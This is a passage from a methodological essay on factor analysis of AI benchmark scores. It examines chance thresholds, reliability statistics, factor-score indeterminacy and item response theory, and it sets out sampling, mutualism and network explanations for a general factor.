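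A large eigenvalue doesn't identify its source either. Suppose 200 models take four benchmarks, half the questions in benchmark B are copied from benchmark A, and answers to different questions are otherwise unrelated. A and B then correlate at 0.5, and all the other correlations are zero. The first eigenvalue is 1.5 and the threshold is 1.30, so parallel analysis keeps a factor produced entirely by the duplicated questions. Bartlett's test and parallel analysis use the correlations and the size of the table (and, with shuffling, the distribution of scores on each benchmark), so they give the same result for the same table, whether a common ability or shared questions produced it.

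Krakauer concludes more than the test supports. For seven models released within about six months of one another, the first eigenvalue for five benchmarks was 3.87, against a threshold of 2.91. Krakauer calls such results "the strongest evidence against a purely statistical *G*", meaning a general factor that comes from shared training data or from the steady improvement of newer models. The short period makes steady improvement a less likely explanation. But shared training data would produce a large first eigenvalue just as a shared mechanism would, and Krakauer lists overlapping training data among the possible causes of correlated scores.

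### Near-copies of the same model

All these methods treat the rows of the score matrix as independent, but on public leaderboards they often aren't. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries are versions of a few base models, produced by further training, compression or merging with another model. These related entries make the sample look larger than it is, so the chance threshold comes out too low.

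Suppose a leaderboard has 12 unrelated benchmarks and 400 rows, but the rows are ten near-copies of each of 40 base models. The threshold is about 1.38 if a researcher treats all 400 rows as independent, but about 2.40 if they count only the base models. Copying every row ten times doesn't change the correlations, so the largest eigenvalue will still be near 2.40, as it would be for 40 models. About three of the 12 eigenvalues will exceed 1.38 by chance, and the researcher would mistake them for factors.

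Bartlett's test fails in the same way. For 40 independent models and 12 unrelated benchmarks, the statistic is about 66 on average, below the cut-off of 86. With ten copies of each model, the determinant of the correlation matrix stays the same, but n rises to 400 and the statistic rises to about 760.

Shuffling the columns row by row breaks up the families, so it doesn't solve the problem. In the real table, ten near-identical models have similar scores on every benchmark, so one base model that scores well by chance can create a correlation across ten rows. The shuffle scatters those ten scores over the whole column, and the table then behaves like 400 independent rows. It is better to shuffle whole families or to keep one row per base model. Both remedies are a little too strict when the versions differ a lot, since a heavily retrained model adds some information. In that case, the right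 threshold is between 1.38 and 2.40.

Near-copies among the models matter most for weak factors. In Zhu's analysis, the 96 configurations come from 89 distinct base models, and counting only those would raise the threshold from 1.83 to 1.87. With only 20 independent models, it would be about 3.15, still far below the first factor's observed 9.53. Near-copies are therefore unlikely to explain the strong first factor that most studies find. They could much more plausibly explain a fourth or fifth factor that barely passes the threshold.

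### Comparing two factors with chance

Researchers also need a chance comparison when they claim that a factor in AI outputs resembles a factor in human data. The usual measure of resemblance is Tucker's congruence coefficient,

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where x and y are the loadings of the same test on the two factors. It looks like a correlation, but it doesn't subtract the averages, so any two sets of positive loadings will seem similar. If another study found the loadings of the four-benchmark example in exactly the reverse order, from 0.6 for mathematics to 0.9 for reading, the congruence would still be 0.96.

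Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured how high congruence gets by chance. They audited 37 language models as synthetic survey respondents, which some researchers use in place of human participants. Each model received the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, including age, education and job, and filled in four workplace questionnaires as if it were each employee in turn. Each model therefore has its own data table, in which the rows are simulated people.

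For each model and questionnaire, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė extracted three factors and paired them with the most similar factors in the answers of 263 real employees. Searching for the best pairing pushes φ up further. To find out by how much, they shuffled the item labels of the model's loadings 500 times, so that a loading for one question now belonged to another, and repeated the comparison with the human factors each time. The null hypothesis is that the model's loadings have no question-by-question correspondence with the human ones. (Hardy and colleagues use a similar control, in which they assign questions to benchmarks at random.)

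| Questionnaire | Mean congruence | Mean after shuffling | Models above chance, of those with a usable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 35 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 35 |

Compared with chance, the models' result for work performance is far stronger than their result for work engagement, although work engagement has the highest raw congruence. On work engagement, ten models were within the chance range, and one of them had a congruence of 0.856, just above the 0.85 that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė give as the conventional threshold for an identical structure.

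Having 17 questions and three factors can't fully explain the high chance level for work engagement, as they suggest, because the performance questionnaire has 18 questions and three factors. A likelier reason is that, among the real employees, a single general factor dominates the other three questionnaires. Most of their questions load in the same direction, and shuffling similar loadings changes little. The performance questionnaire also contains questions about counterproductive behaviour, which probably load differently from the rest.

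A congruence far above chance shows that the simulated people gave related answers to the same groups of questions as real people did. A language model might manage this from the wording alone, so the congruence doesn't show that the model has the trait in question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also generated answers with a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that imitates the correlations in existing data and involves no language model. They fitted it to data from the 163 employees whose profiles the models had not received. Although the copula has no attitude to work, the correlations between its answers matched the human ones about as well as those of the best language model did, with similarities of 0.805 and 0.807 respectively.

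### Statistics that only describe the scores

Some common statistics neither make a comparison with chance nor assume a latent variable. The mean correlation is the simplest. It is 0.56 in the four-benchmark example and 0.79 in Zhu's data. The share of variance carried by the first principal component is another, and it contains almost the same information. If the correlations are all fairly similar, with a mean of r, the share is close to

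r + (1 − r)/K

For the four-benchmark example, this gives 0.56 + 0.44/4 = 0.67, which matches the actual share of 67 per cent. For Zhu's 12 benchmarks, it gives 81 per cent, close to the actual 79.4 per cent. A paper that reports both a high mean correlation and a dominant first component is therefore reporting the same finding twice.

With five benchmarks, the first component must carry at least 20 per cent of the variance even if the scores are unrelated, and in small samples its share is much larger by chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on five benchmarks, the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalue was 2.91, or 58 per cent of the variance, which is within the 40 to 60 per cent that Krakauer cites as typical of human intelligence tests. Krakauer's result of 90 per cent, from 19 models and five benchmarks, is far above chance, but comparing it directly with the human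 range means little unless the number of tests and the spread of ability are similar.

The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure (KMO) describes how widely the tests overlap. It uses partial correlations. The partial correlation between two benchmarks is the correlation that remains after a linear regression has removed whatever the other benchmarks can predict. If r stands for the ordinary correlations and p for the partial ones, then

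KMO = Σr² / (Σr² + Σp²)

A KMO near 1 means that very little correlation remains between any two benchmarks after controlling for the others. In the four-benchmark example, the correlation between mathematics and coding falls from 0.72 to a partial correlation of 0.51. The squared correlations add up to 1.93 and the squared partial correlations to 0.51, so the KMO is 0.79.

Zhu's data have a KMO of 0.933, above the 0.8 that Zhu uses as the threshold for a suitable table. The four-benchmark example falls just short of 0.8, even though a single factor produced every number in it. With so few benchmarks, the others can't account for most of what any two have in common. The KMO is low for the trivial factor from the 4,000 models, at only 0.57 with five benchmarks and correlations of 0.05. It is therefore a useful addition to a significance test, but it doesn't show why the benchmarks overlap.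 Twelve benchmarks could have a KMO as high as Zhu's because the same training data improves scores on all of them.

### Testing a second factor against the first

Ordinary parallel analysis sets too high a threshold for the second factor when the first is strong. Zhu's 12 eigenvalues must add up to 12, and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other 11. To pass the threshold of 1.57, the second would have had to be almost two-thirds of that remainder. The threshold comes from tables with no factors, where the first eigenvalue is a much smaller share of the total. Such tables are the wrong comparison for the second factor once a researcher has accepted a strong first one.

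Revised parallel analysis changes the comparison at each step. It still compares the first factor with unrelated columns. If the first factor passes, the researcher fits a one-factor model to the real correlations, simulates many tables of the same size from that model, and records the second eigenvalue of each. The null hypothesis is now that one factor is enough. If the real second eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones, the researcher keeps a second factor, simulates from a two-factor model, and tests the third.

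This could change the number of factors in Zhu's data. If a single factor with equal loadings had produced that table, the second eigenvalue would be about 0.4 in a sample of 96, but the observed value is 0.91. A benchmark that correlates weakly with all the others could raise the simulated value, so the result isn't certain without the full calculation. But Zhu also reports that the four-factor model has the best BIC. Ilić and Gignac also found that parallel analysis and model fit conflicted.

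The revision makes parallel analysis better at counting factors, but it doesn't change the test of the first factor, so it adds no evidence that the first factor is an ability. For later factors, a rejection shows that the model with fewer factors doesn't reproduce the correlations. Either a second ability or two benchmarks that share questions would have that effect. The later steps also depend on a fitted factor model, so they no longer compare the data with chance alone. If that model is wrong, for example because the loadings differ between families of AI models, the simulated threshold will be wrong too.

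## Which statistics already assume a latent ability?

Most numbers in a factor analysis, other than chance comparisons, depend on a theory about what produces the scores. Loadings, reliability coefficients and ability estimates are model-dependent statistics, which have their intended meaning only if a particular latent-variable model is true. The software calculates them whether or not the model is true, so a high value isn't evidence for the model.

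### Loadings and communalities

With one common factor, an AI model's score on benchmark j is

xⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

In the four-benchmark example, coding has a loading λ of 0.8. If one AI model is a standard deviation above another on the factor, its coding score should be 0.8 standard deviations higher on average. Reading this as an effect means claiming that the first model codes better *because* it has more of the ability. That is true only if the factor stands for something real that influences the scores, and the leftovers are unrelated to it and to one another. Otherwise the 0.8 is still a correct summary, because the four loadings reproduce the six correlations, but it doesn't measure the effect of an ability on coding.

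A loading can also combine two effects. Suppose four other tests are all multiple-choice, and each score has a loading of 0.5 on knowledge and 0.5 on an uncorrelated skill at guessing from the answer options. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.5, half of it from knowledge and half from guessing. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with loadings of 0.71. A researcher who named the factor "knowledge" would overstate the effect of knowledge and could not detect the mistake from the correlations.

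The communality of a test is the share of its variance that the common factors account for, where "common" means shared among the tests in the battery. With uncorrelated factors, it is the sum of the test's squared loadings, so reading comprehension has a communality of 0.6² = 0.36. The other 64 per cent can include variance that the test would share with tests outside the battery, so it may not all be noise or peculiar to that test. If we add a second reading test, and the two share a reading factor on which each loads at 0.5, the communality of the first rises to 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, even though the AI models' answers haven't changed.

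### Rotation

With two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings fit the data equally well, because for any invertible matrix T,

Λf = (ΛT)(T⁻¹f)

The right-hand side has new factors, T⁻¹f, and new loadings, ΛT, but every measure of fit stays the same.

Suppose that three mathematics tests correlate with one another at 0.58, that three language tests do the same, and that each mathematics test correlates with each language test at 0.42. At least three descriptions reproduce these correlations exactly:

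| Description | Loadings of each mathematics test | Loadings of each language test | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping skills | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0 |
| A general level and a contrast | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.71 and −0.28 | 0 |
| Two separate but related skills | 0.76 and 0 | 0 and 0.76 | 0.72 |

Only the second description contains a general factor. Researchers usually use a rotation rule to choose a description, then name each factor after the tests with the highest loadings on it. A name such as "reasoning" therefore applies to a factor in one rotation, and another rotation with the same fit might contain no factor that the name describes.

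This doesn't make every claim about factors arbitrary. Rotation doesn't change the number of factors or the communalities. A researcher can also predict which loadings will be zero, as in the third description, and many correlation tables would be inconsistent with that prediction.

### Alpha and omega

The reliability of a total score is the correlation it would have with the total from an equivalent, independent set of tests. Researchers rarely have a second set, so they estimate reliability from the first. The most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha,

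α = K/(K − 1) × (1 − V₁/V)

where K is the number of tests or questions, V₁ is the sum of their separate variances and V is the variance of the total. In the four-benchmark example, V₁ is 4 and V is 4 plus twice the sum of the six correlations, or 10.7. Alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10.7) = 0.83.

Alpha equals the reliability only if all the tests reflect the same true score equally strongly, a condition called essential tau-equivalence. Sijtsma (2009), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, calls this condition unrealistic for test data. If it fails but the errors are still uncorrelated, alpha is lower than the reliability. If the errors correlate, for instance because several questions share a passage, alpha can also be higher than the reliability.

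A high alpha doesn't prove that the questions measure one thing, though many researchers read it that way. Sijtsma shows this with three invented tests of six questions each. In the first, every pair of questions correlates at 0.16, so there is one factor. In the second, the questions form two groups of three and correlate at 0.40 within a group and zero between groups. In the third, they form three pairs and correlate at 0.80 within a pair and zero between pairs. The tests have one, two and three factors, but alpha is 0.533 for all of them, because for a fixed number of questions it depends only on the ratio of the average covariance to the average variance.

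Alpha also rises with the number of questions, and AI benchmarks have many, so a high alpha doesn't show that one dimension is present. For example, if a benchmark has 500 mathematics questions and 500 reading questions, with correlations of only 0.10 between questions on the same subject and zero between questions on different subjects, its alpha is 0.98.

A high alpha may not even show that there is a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examines language models' answers to psychological questionnaires. When agreeing with a question almost always raised the trait score, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. When the questionnaire balanced such questions with reversed ones (roughly, "I am talkative" against "I am quiet"), the average correlation fell to nearly zero and alpha turned negative, reaching −0.52 on one behavioural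 task. A model that tends to agree with everything would produce both results. Human answers were less consistent than the models' on the first kind of questionnaire and more consistent on the second, as one would expect if people were responding to the content.

McDonald's omega avoids the demand for equal loadings by using the factor model directly:

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σψ)

Here ψ is the variance in each test that the factor does not explain. In the running example, omega is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)² / 10.7 = 0.84, slightly above alpha because the loadings differ. In practice the two are often close. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated both for their 37 simulated survey samples, the gap between language models and humans was almost the same with either statistic.

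*A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* says that omega can approximate reliability only if the one-factor model is acceptable for the data. Even then, omega can reflect things other than the ability the factor is named after. For the four multiple-choice tests above, omega is 0.80, but knowledge contributes only 0.40 and guessing contributes the rest. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which studies language models that grade other systems' outputs, found high omegas in several cases where the results shifted strongly with the wording of the prompt. This can happen because omega uses only covariances, so a rewording that lowered every grade by one point would leave it unchanged.

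Some statisticians reject the idea that alpha assumes a single factor. *To Check or Not to Check*, a comment on a checklist for questionnaire research, argues that alpha needs only questions that are representative of some domain. Alpha then estimates how well the score would generalize to other questions from that domain, however many abilities they require. This interpretation suits benchmarks whose questions are a random sample from a large pool. But because it allows any number of abilities, it doesn't support using alpha as evidence of a single one.

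When a battery has several factors, researchers often report omega hierarchical, the share of variance in the total score that the general factor accounts for. The numerator uses only the loadings on that factor. The three descriptions of the six mathematics and language tests fit the same data equally well, but omega hierarchical depends on which one the analyst uses. It is 0.88 under the second description. Under the first, it would be 0.44 if the analyst treated either factor as general. The third has no general factor, so the formula can't be applied.

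### Correlations corrected for unreliability

Random error weakens correlations. To estimate what two tests would correlate at without it, researchers use the formula that Spearman applied to his schoolchildren's marks:

r corrected = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The formula is correct if the errors are purely random and unrelated across the two tests, and the reliabilities are right. Researchers usually estimate reliability with alpha, which tends to be too low, so the corrected correlation tends to be too high.

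The data in Ilić and Gignac (2024), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, show that correcting a correlation for unreliability can give an impossible value. The study reports the correlations among 12 tests and an alpha for each. A test of quantitative reasoning and a test of high-school mathematics correlate at 0.56, and their alphas are 0.74 and 0.72, so the corrected correlation is a plausible 0.77. But two composites of knowledge questions, on ethics and law and on miscellaneous topics, correlate at 0.99, with alphas of 0.97 and 0.87, so the corrected correlation is 1.08, above the maximum of 1. The alpha of 0.87 is probably too low, because Ilić and Gignac calculated it from a few subtests on different topics instead of from more than 1,000 single questions.

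An over-correction that stays below 1 is harder to notice. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) reports that psychological scales correlate more strongly in data from language models than in human answers. After the researchers corrected the human correlations with alpha, the ratio of model to human correlations dropped to around 1, in line with their hypothesis that the models filter out random error. The hypothesis may be right, but they corrected only the human correlations. If the alphas were below the true reliabilities, the corrected correlations are too high, and some of the agreement comes from over-correction.

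### Factor scores

Researchers often want to know where each AI model stands on a factor, for example to rank models by general capability. They estimate this with a weighted sum of the observed scores. For one factor, the weights that give the highest possible correlation with it are proportional to λ/ψ, so a test counts for more if it has a high loading and little left over. In the running example, the best estimate is

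f̂ = 0.55A + 0.26B + 0.16C + 0.11D

with all scores standardised. If the factor model is false, f̂ is merely a weighted average in which mathematics counts five times as much as reading.

Even if the model is true and every loading is known exactly, f̂ isn't the factor. The squared correlation between them is

ρ² = S / (1 + S), where S = Σ(λ²/ψ)

For the four benchmarks, S is 7.56 and ρ² is about 0.88. Testing more AI models would not remove the remaining 12 per cent, because each one has four known scores but five unknowns, its factor value and four leftovers. Many sets of factor values therefore fit the equations exactly. This is called factor-score indeterminacy.

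Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, sets out how to construct them. Take any standardised variable s that is unrelated to the four scores. Then

f₁ = f̂ + √(1 − ρ²) × s

has the right variance and the right correlation with every benchmark, so it qualifies as the factor. So does f₂, which subtracts the last term instead of adding it. The correlation between f₁ and f₂ is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or 2ρ² − 1. In the example, this is about 0.77, so two equally admissible sets of "true" scores can disagree substantially about which models are more capable. The variable s could even be the length of the models' names, as long as it is unrelated to their scores.

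Edwin Wilson raised this problem when he reviewed Spearman's 1927 book on intelligence, and psychologists have argued about it on and off ever since. In the 1980s, David Bartholomew replied that the problem is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, which researchers can report as a range. In the running example, the 95 per cent range for an AI model with an estimate of 1 would be 0.33 to 1.67. Peeters agrees that researchers should report this range but doesn't think it solves the problem. The estimates still lack some properties that the factor has in the model. For instance, their variance is 0.88 instead of 1, and they correlate with the estimated leftovers. He concludes that the loadings don't strictly determine what a factor means.

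Bartholomew's reply seems good enough if the goal is to rank models. It is less adequate for saying what the factor *is*, because f₁ and f₂ may relate quite differently to variables outside the battery. Like a principal component, f̂ also can't cause the scores, because it is a combination of them, as *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators* (2016) points out. Raising an AI model's mathematics score by any means, including leaked answers, raises its f̂.

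More tests reduce the indeterminacy. With 40 benchmarks that repeat the example's four loadings ten times, ρ² rises to 0.987 and the lowest possible correlation to 0.97. Peeters proves that the problem disappears as the number of tests grows without limit, provided that the new tests depend on the same factors. Strong general factors in large batteries are therefore fairly safe from this problem, but small factors are not. If a factor rests on two tests with loadings of 0.58 and is unrelated to the other factors, ρ² is about 0.5, and two admissible sets of scores can be uncorrelated. Two of the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in safety benchmarks rest on two benchmarks each. According to the documentation of the Personality Project's R package for factor analysis, researchers rarely report the problem, though they have known of it for almost a century.

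### Abilities from item response theory

Item response theory applies the S-shaped curve of the Epoch index to single questions. In its two-parameter version, the probability that an AI model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope. The software looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

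As with the Epoch index, the zero point and the unit are conventions. The probabilities stay the same if you add 100 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that setting the scale does not establish several other conditions. The questions have to share one dimension, answers have to be independent given ability, the curve has to suit each question, and the questions have to work the same way for different groups of models.

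If performance depends on more than one dimension, the ability estimate blends them. Suppose a benchmark has 50 mathematics and 50 reading questions, all with the same slope and difficulty. One model gets every mathematics question right and every reading question wrong, and another does the reverse. Both receive the same ability estimate, and the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance on every question, which is wrong for all 100 of them. When the slopes are known, the estimate depends only on the sum of the slopes of the questions a model got right. If no latent ability exists, θ is only a nonlinear rescaling of that sum.

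Independence matters because the software multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers together. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that answers can be dependent even if a language model remembers nothing from one question to the next. Two questions may both depend on something besides the main ability, such as familiarity with a notation. Success on one then predicts success on the other even after accounting for the main ability, and the estimate of θ looks more precise than it is. For example, 100 independent questions with a slope of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability give a standard error of 0.20. If they are really ten questions in ten near-identical versions each, the software still gives 0.20, but the true error is about 0.63.

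*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesises that a single latent ability may suffice because all language models learn mainly by predicting internet text, and checks this on exam questions from five subjects. The argument gives a reason to expect a large first factor in tests of knowledge. It is less convincing for behaviour that developers add in later training, such as refusing harmful requests, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found benchmarks with strong negative correlations. *Efficient Detection* also relies on the assumption to find faulty questions. If the assumption is wrong, a sound question that measures a second ability could look faulty.

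### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac use most of these statistics. They cut 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard to 591 by removing models that were too similar to others. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. Before the analysis, they dropped some questions that models with high scores on the rest of the test were no more likely to answer correctly. This is common practice, but it makes each test more uniform and raises its alpha.

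Ilić and Gignac's planned model had four group factors, one for each ability, under a general factor. It failed because two of the group factors had negative leftover variances, and a variance can't be negative. Parallel analysis then suggested a single dimension, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. Its Tucker–Lewis index (TLI), a fit index similar to the CFI, was 0.814, and they wanted at least 0.95. A two-factor model raised the TLI only to 0.870, and its factors correlated at 0.78. One factor can be clearly larger than chance would produce, as parallel analysis indicated, and still fail to reproduce the correlations, as the TLI indicated.

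They next tried a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower one, in this case for knowledge and reading. They let the parts of the scores that the factors don't explain correlate within two pairs of tests, because those pairs correlated at 0.95 and 0.97. They added a third pair when the software indicated that this would improve the fit. Each pair is an exception to local independence. The final model had a TLI of 0.977. Its RMSEA was 0.089, above their own limit of 0.08, but they accepted it because another measure of misfit was very low.

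In this model, the general factor accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and Ilić and Gignac report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. The published figures suggest a somewhat lower value, near 0.87 if all the tests count equally. The general loadings average 0.81 across 12 tests, which gives a numerator of about 94, and the correlations give a total variance of about 108. Ilić and Gignac may have used raw percentage scores, which give more weight to tests with a wider spread.

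Both values are high, but they depend on a model that Ilić and Gignac reached after three others had failed on the same data. They found similar results in two larger samples, which suggests that the way they removed near-copies didn't distort the findings. Those samples include the same 591 models, so they aren't an independent test of the bifactor structure. The positive correlations are well supported, but the 65.6 per cent is a description under one reasonable model.

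Ilić and Gignac note that the factor is stronger than its human counterpart, which usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance, and suggest that the AI tests' higher reliability is one reason. Correcting for unreliability accounts for only part of the difference. Human tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, which would rise to between 0.56 and 0.67 with the reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.80 that Ilić and Gignac consider realistic. The average correlation for AI models is still higher, at about 0.75 after the same correction. The narrow choice of tests may explain some of the remaining difference, since none of the 12 involved spatial problems.

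That gap in the battery is one reason Ilić and Gignac didn't call the factor "artificial general intelligence". Another is Gignac's earlier argument, with Eva Szodorai, that an intelligence test has to use novel problems. A language model may have trained on a lot of material like the test questions, and its score would then reflect achievement, as a school exam score does, more than an ability to solve new problems. Ilić and Gignac included "achievement" in their title, but they chose the neutral term "artificial general ability" for the factor and left the question open, because either general intelligence or broad achievement could produce the same loadings.

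## Can test scores correlate without a common ability?

A common ability would make test scores correlate, but so would other causes. The tests might draw on many of the same small skills, or improvement in one ability might lead to improvement in others. Some of these causes produce exactly the correlations that a single factor would, so a researcher can find a strong general factor, and even a perfectly fitting one-factor model, when no general ability exists.

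### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to give the first demonstration that test scores can correlate without a common ability. Two totals correlate if they share some dice. If one total uses 20 dice, another uses 21, and five dice count in both, the correlation is 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson designed ten imaginary tests this way with 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted in only one test each. The other 36 counted in several tests, but none counted in more than five, so the design had no general factor.

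Thomson and his students threw the whole set of dice 36 times, as if testing 36 boys, and then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, which required the columns of the correlation table to correlate with one another at about 1 after allowing for sampling error. The correlations between the four pairs of columns that qualified for the test averaged 1.04, so anyone who didn't know about the dice would have reported a general factor. The expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a design that did have a general factor. Thomson estimated that it would take more than 1,000 boys to tell the two designs apart.

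He admitted that he had chosen the overlaps rather than setting them at random. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because the mathematics did not settle the question.

### Sampling from a pool

In a later version, Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, supposes that the mind has a large pool of elements, which he calls bonds, and that each test depends on a random sample of them, so tests overlap by chance. He leaves open what a bond is. Tests differ in "richness", the fraction p of the pool they depend on.

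Suppose every AI model has N = 100 elements, whose strengths vary independently from model to model with a variance of 1. A benchmark score is the sum of the strengths of the elements it depends on. Mathematics depends on 81 elements, coding on 64, science on 49 and reading on 36, with each set drawn at random from the 100.

The variance of a sum of independent elements is the number of elements, pᵢN for benchmark i. Two scores covary only through the elements they share, and each shared element adds 1 to the covariance. An element has a chance of pᵢ of counting in benchmark i and, independently, a chance of pⱼ of counting in benchmark j, so the expected number of shared elements is pᵢpⱼN. The expected correlation is therefore

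r = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

Mathematics and coding share 51.84 elements on average, which gives a correlation of √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. The other five correlations are 0.63, 0.54, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. These six values make up the complete table from the running example, which a single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 also produces.

The correlations from any one draw of elements will differ slightly from these values, typically by 0.03 for mathematics and coding and by 0.06 for science and reading. With 10,000 elements, the differences are ten times smaller. Thomson calculated the effect of pool size for tiny pools by counting every possible overlap, or 1,078,110 cases for 12 elements. The variance of the departures from a one-factor pattern fell from 0.040 with six elements to 0.018 with 12.

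The two models imply the same correlations but divide the variance very differently. In the factor model, 42.5 per cent of the variance in the four benchmarks is specific to single benchmarks, whereas in the sampling model only about 6 per cent comes from elements that only one benchmark uses. Thomson thought factor analysts exaggerated the specific variance by insisting on as few common factors as possible.

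Unlike Spearman, Thomson concluded that a one-factor pattern shows the mind has hardly any structure, because the pattern appears when tests can draw on any combination of elements with equal ease. Elements that regularly go together, perhaps because people learned them together, would form a "sub-pool" and show up as an additional factor.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two defenders of the general factor, raised three objections to this theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should depend on few elements. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. And brain damage can cause very specific impairments, whereas damage to elements that most tests share should impair performance on most tests. The first two objections are hard to answer because no one has an independent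 way to count a test's elements. The third is weaker, since damage to a few elements would affect only the tests that use them.

### A general ability in pieces?

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson assumed the general ability he wanted to explain away. In Tredoux's view, an element that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and "richness" is another name for a loading on the general factor.

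The arithmetic partly supports him. If we add up all 100 elements in each AI model, the total correlates with the four benchmarks at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which are the loadings. When we hold the total fixed, the expected correlations between benchmarks are zero. The total therefore meets all the factor model's requirements for a factor. Thomson himself described the general factor as an index of the span of the whole mind.

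But the total isn't a cause in Spearman's sense. If a developer strengthens one element, the total rises, but only the benchmarks that use that element improve. For 64 of the 100 elements, the reading score wouldn't change. Tredoux's argument is also weaker against the dice of 1916, none of which counted in more than half the tests.

Tredoux's second objection is that a theory of intelligence should explain what coordinates the steps in solving a problem, and the sampling model doesn't. A hard problem often needs several steps in the right order, and adding more elements doesn't put the steps in order. This is a fair criticism of the model as a theory of thinking, but it doesn't affect what the model shows about correlations.

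### Abilities that help one another grow

Another explanation, called mutualism, needs no overlap between tests. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. For example, better short-term memory helps a child learn strategies, and better strategies help the child use memory more efficiently. In the paper's analogy, if lakes with better water also had more kinds of plants and animals, the measurements would show a general factor, but an ecologist would explain it by the interactions within each lake.

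Their equation for the growth of ability i is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ its growth rate, and Kᵢ the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is the help that ability i gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. The first term slows growth as the ability approaches its limit, and the second adds the help. Growth stops when

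xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

Suppose there are four abilities whose limits are independent and vary equally from person to person, and every M is 0.2. If someone's limit for one ability is one unit higher, that ability ends up 1.25 units higher and each of the others 0.42 higher. Every pair of abilities then correlates at 0.67. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with four loadings of 0.82, although nothing in the equations acts directly on all four abilities. If every M is 0.1, the correlation is only 0.27. If every M is a third or more, the abilities grow indefinitely, so the model works only for moderate amounts of help.

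Test scores can still all correlate positively when some abilities have no effect on each other or even hinder each other. Mutualism could also explain why tests in early childhood predict later intelligence poorly, since at that age the abilities have had little time to influence one another.

### Processes that limit many tests

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, keeps Thomson's idea that tests overlap but is more specific about what they share. Each problem requires some processes from its own domain, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, such as keeping attention on the goal or updating working memory. Tests differ in which executive processes they require, but so many tests require these processes that scores correlate widely.

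Strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a person has a 90 per cent chance of understanding the words in a problem and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of keeping track of its conditions. The chance of solving it is 45 per cent, and a perfect vocabulary would raise that only to 50 per cent. A weak executive process therefore limits scores on many different tests. The theory predicts higher correlations among weaker solvers because these limits affect them more often.

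Krakauer explains that in the sampling, mutualism and process overlap theories, the general factor is a statistical regularity but not a single causal entity.

### Factors and networks with the same fit

A network model connects the tests directly, without a latent variable. In its most common form, the link between two tests is their partial correlation, controlling for the other tests. In the running example, mathematics has links of 0.51 with coding, 0.35 with science and 0.26 with reading. The remaining three links are 0.18, 0.14 and 0.09. A network with these six links implies exactly the same correlations as the single-factor model. If the scores are normally distributed, both models give any dataset the same probability, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

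The factor model will have the better BIC because it has only four loadings, while the network has six links. This means the factor model is a shorter description, which doesn't show that a common cause exists. Someone could also describe the network with four numbers by requiring its links to follow the pattern set by the loadings.

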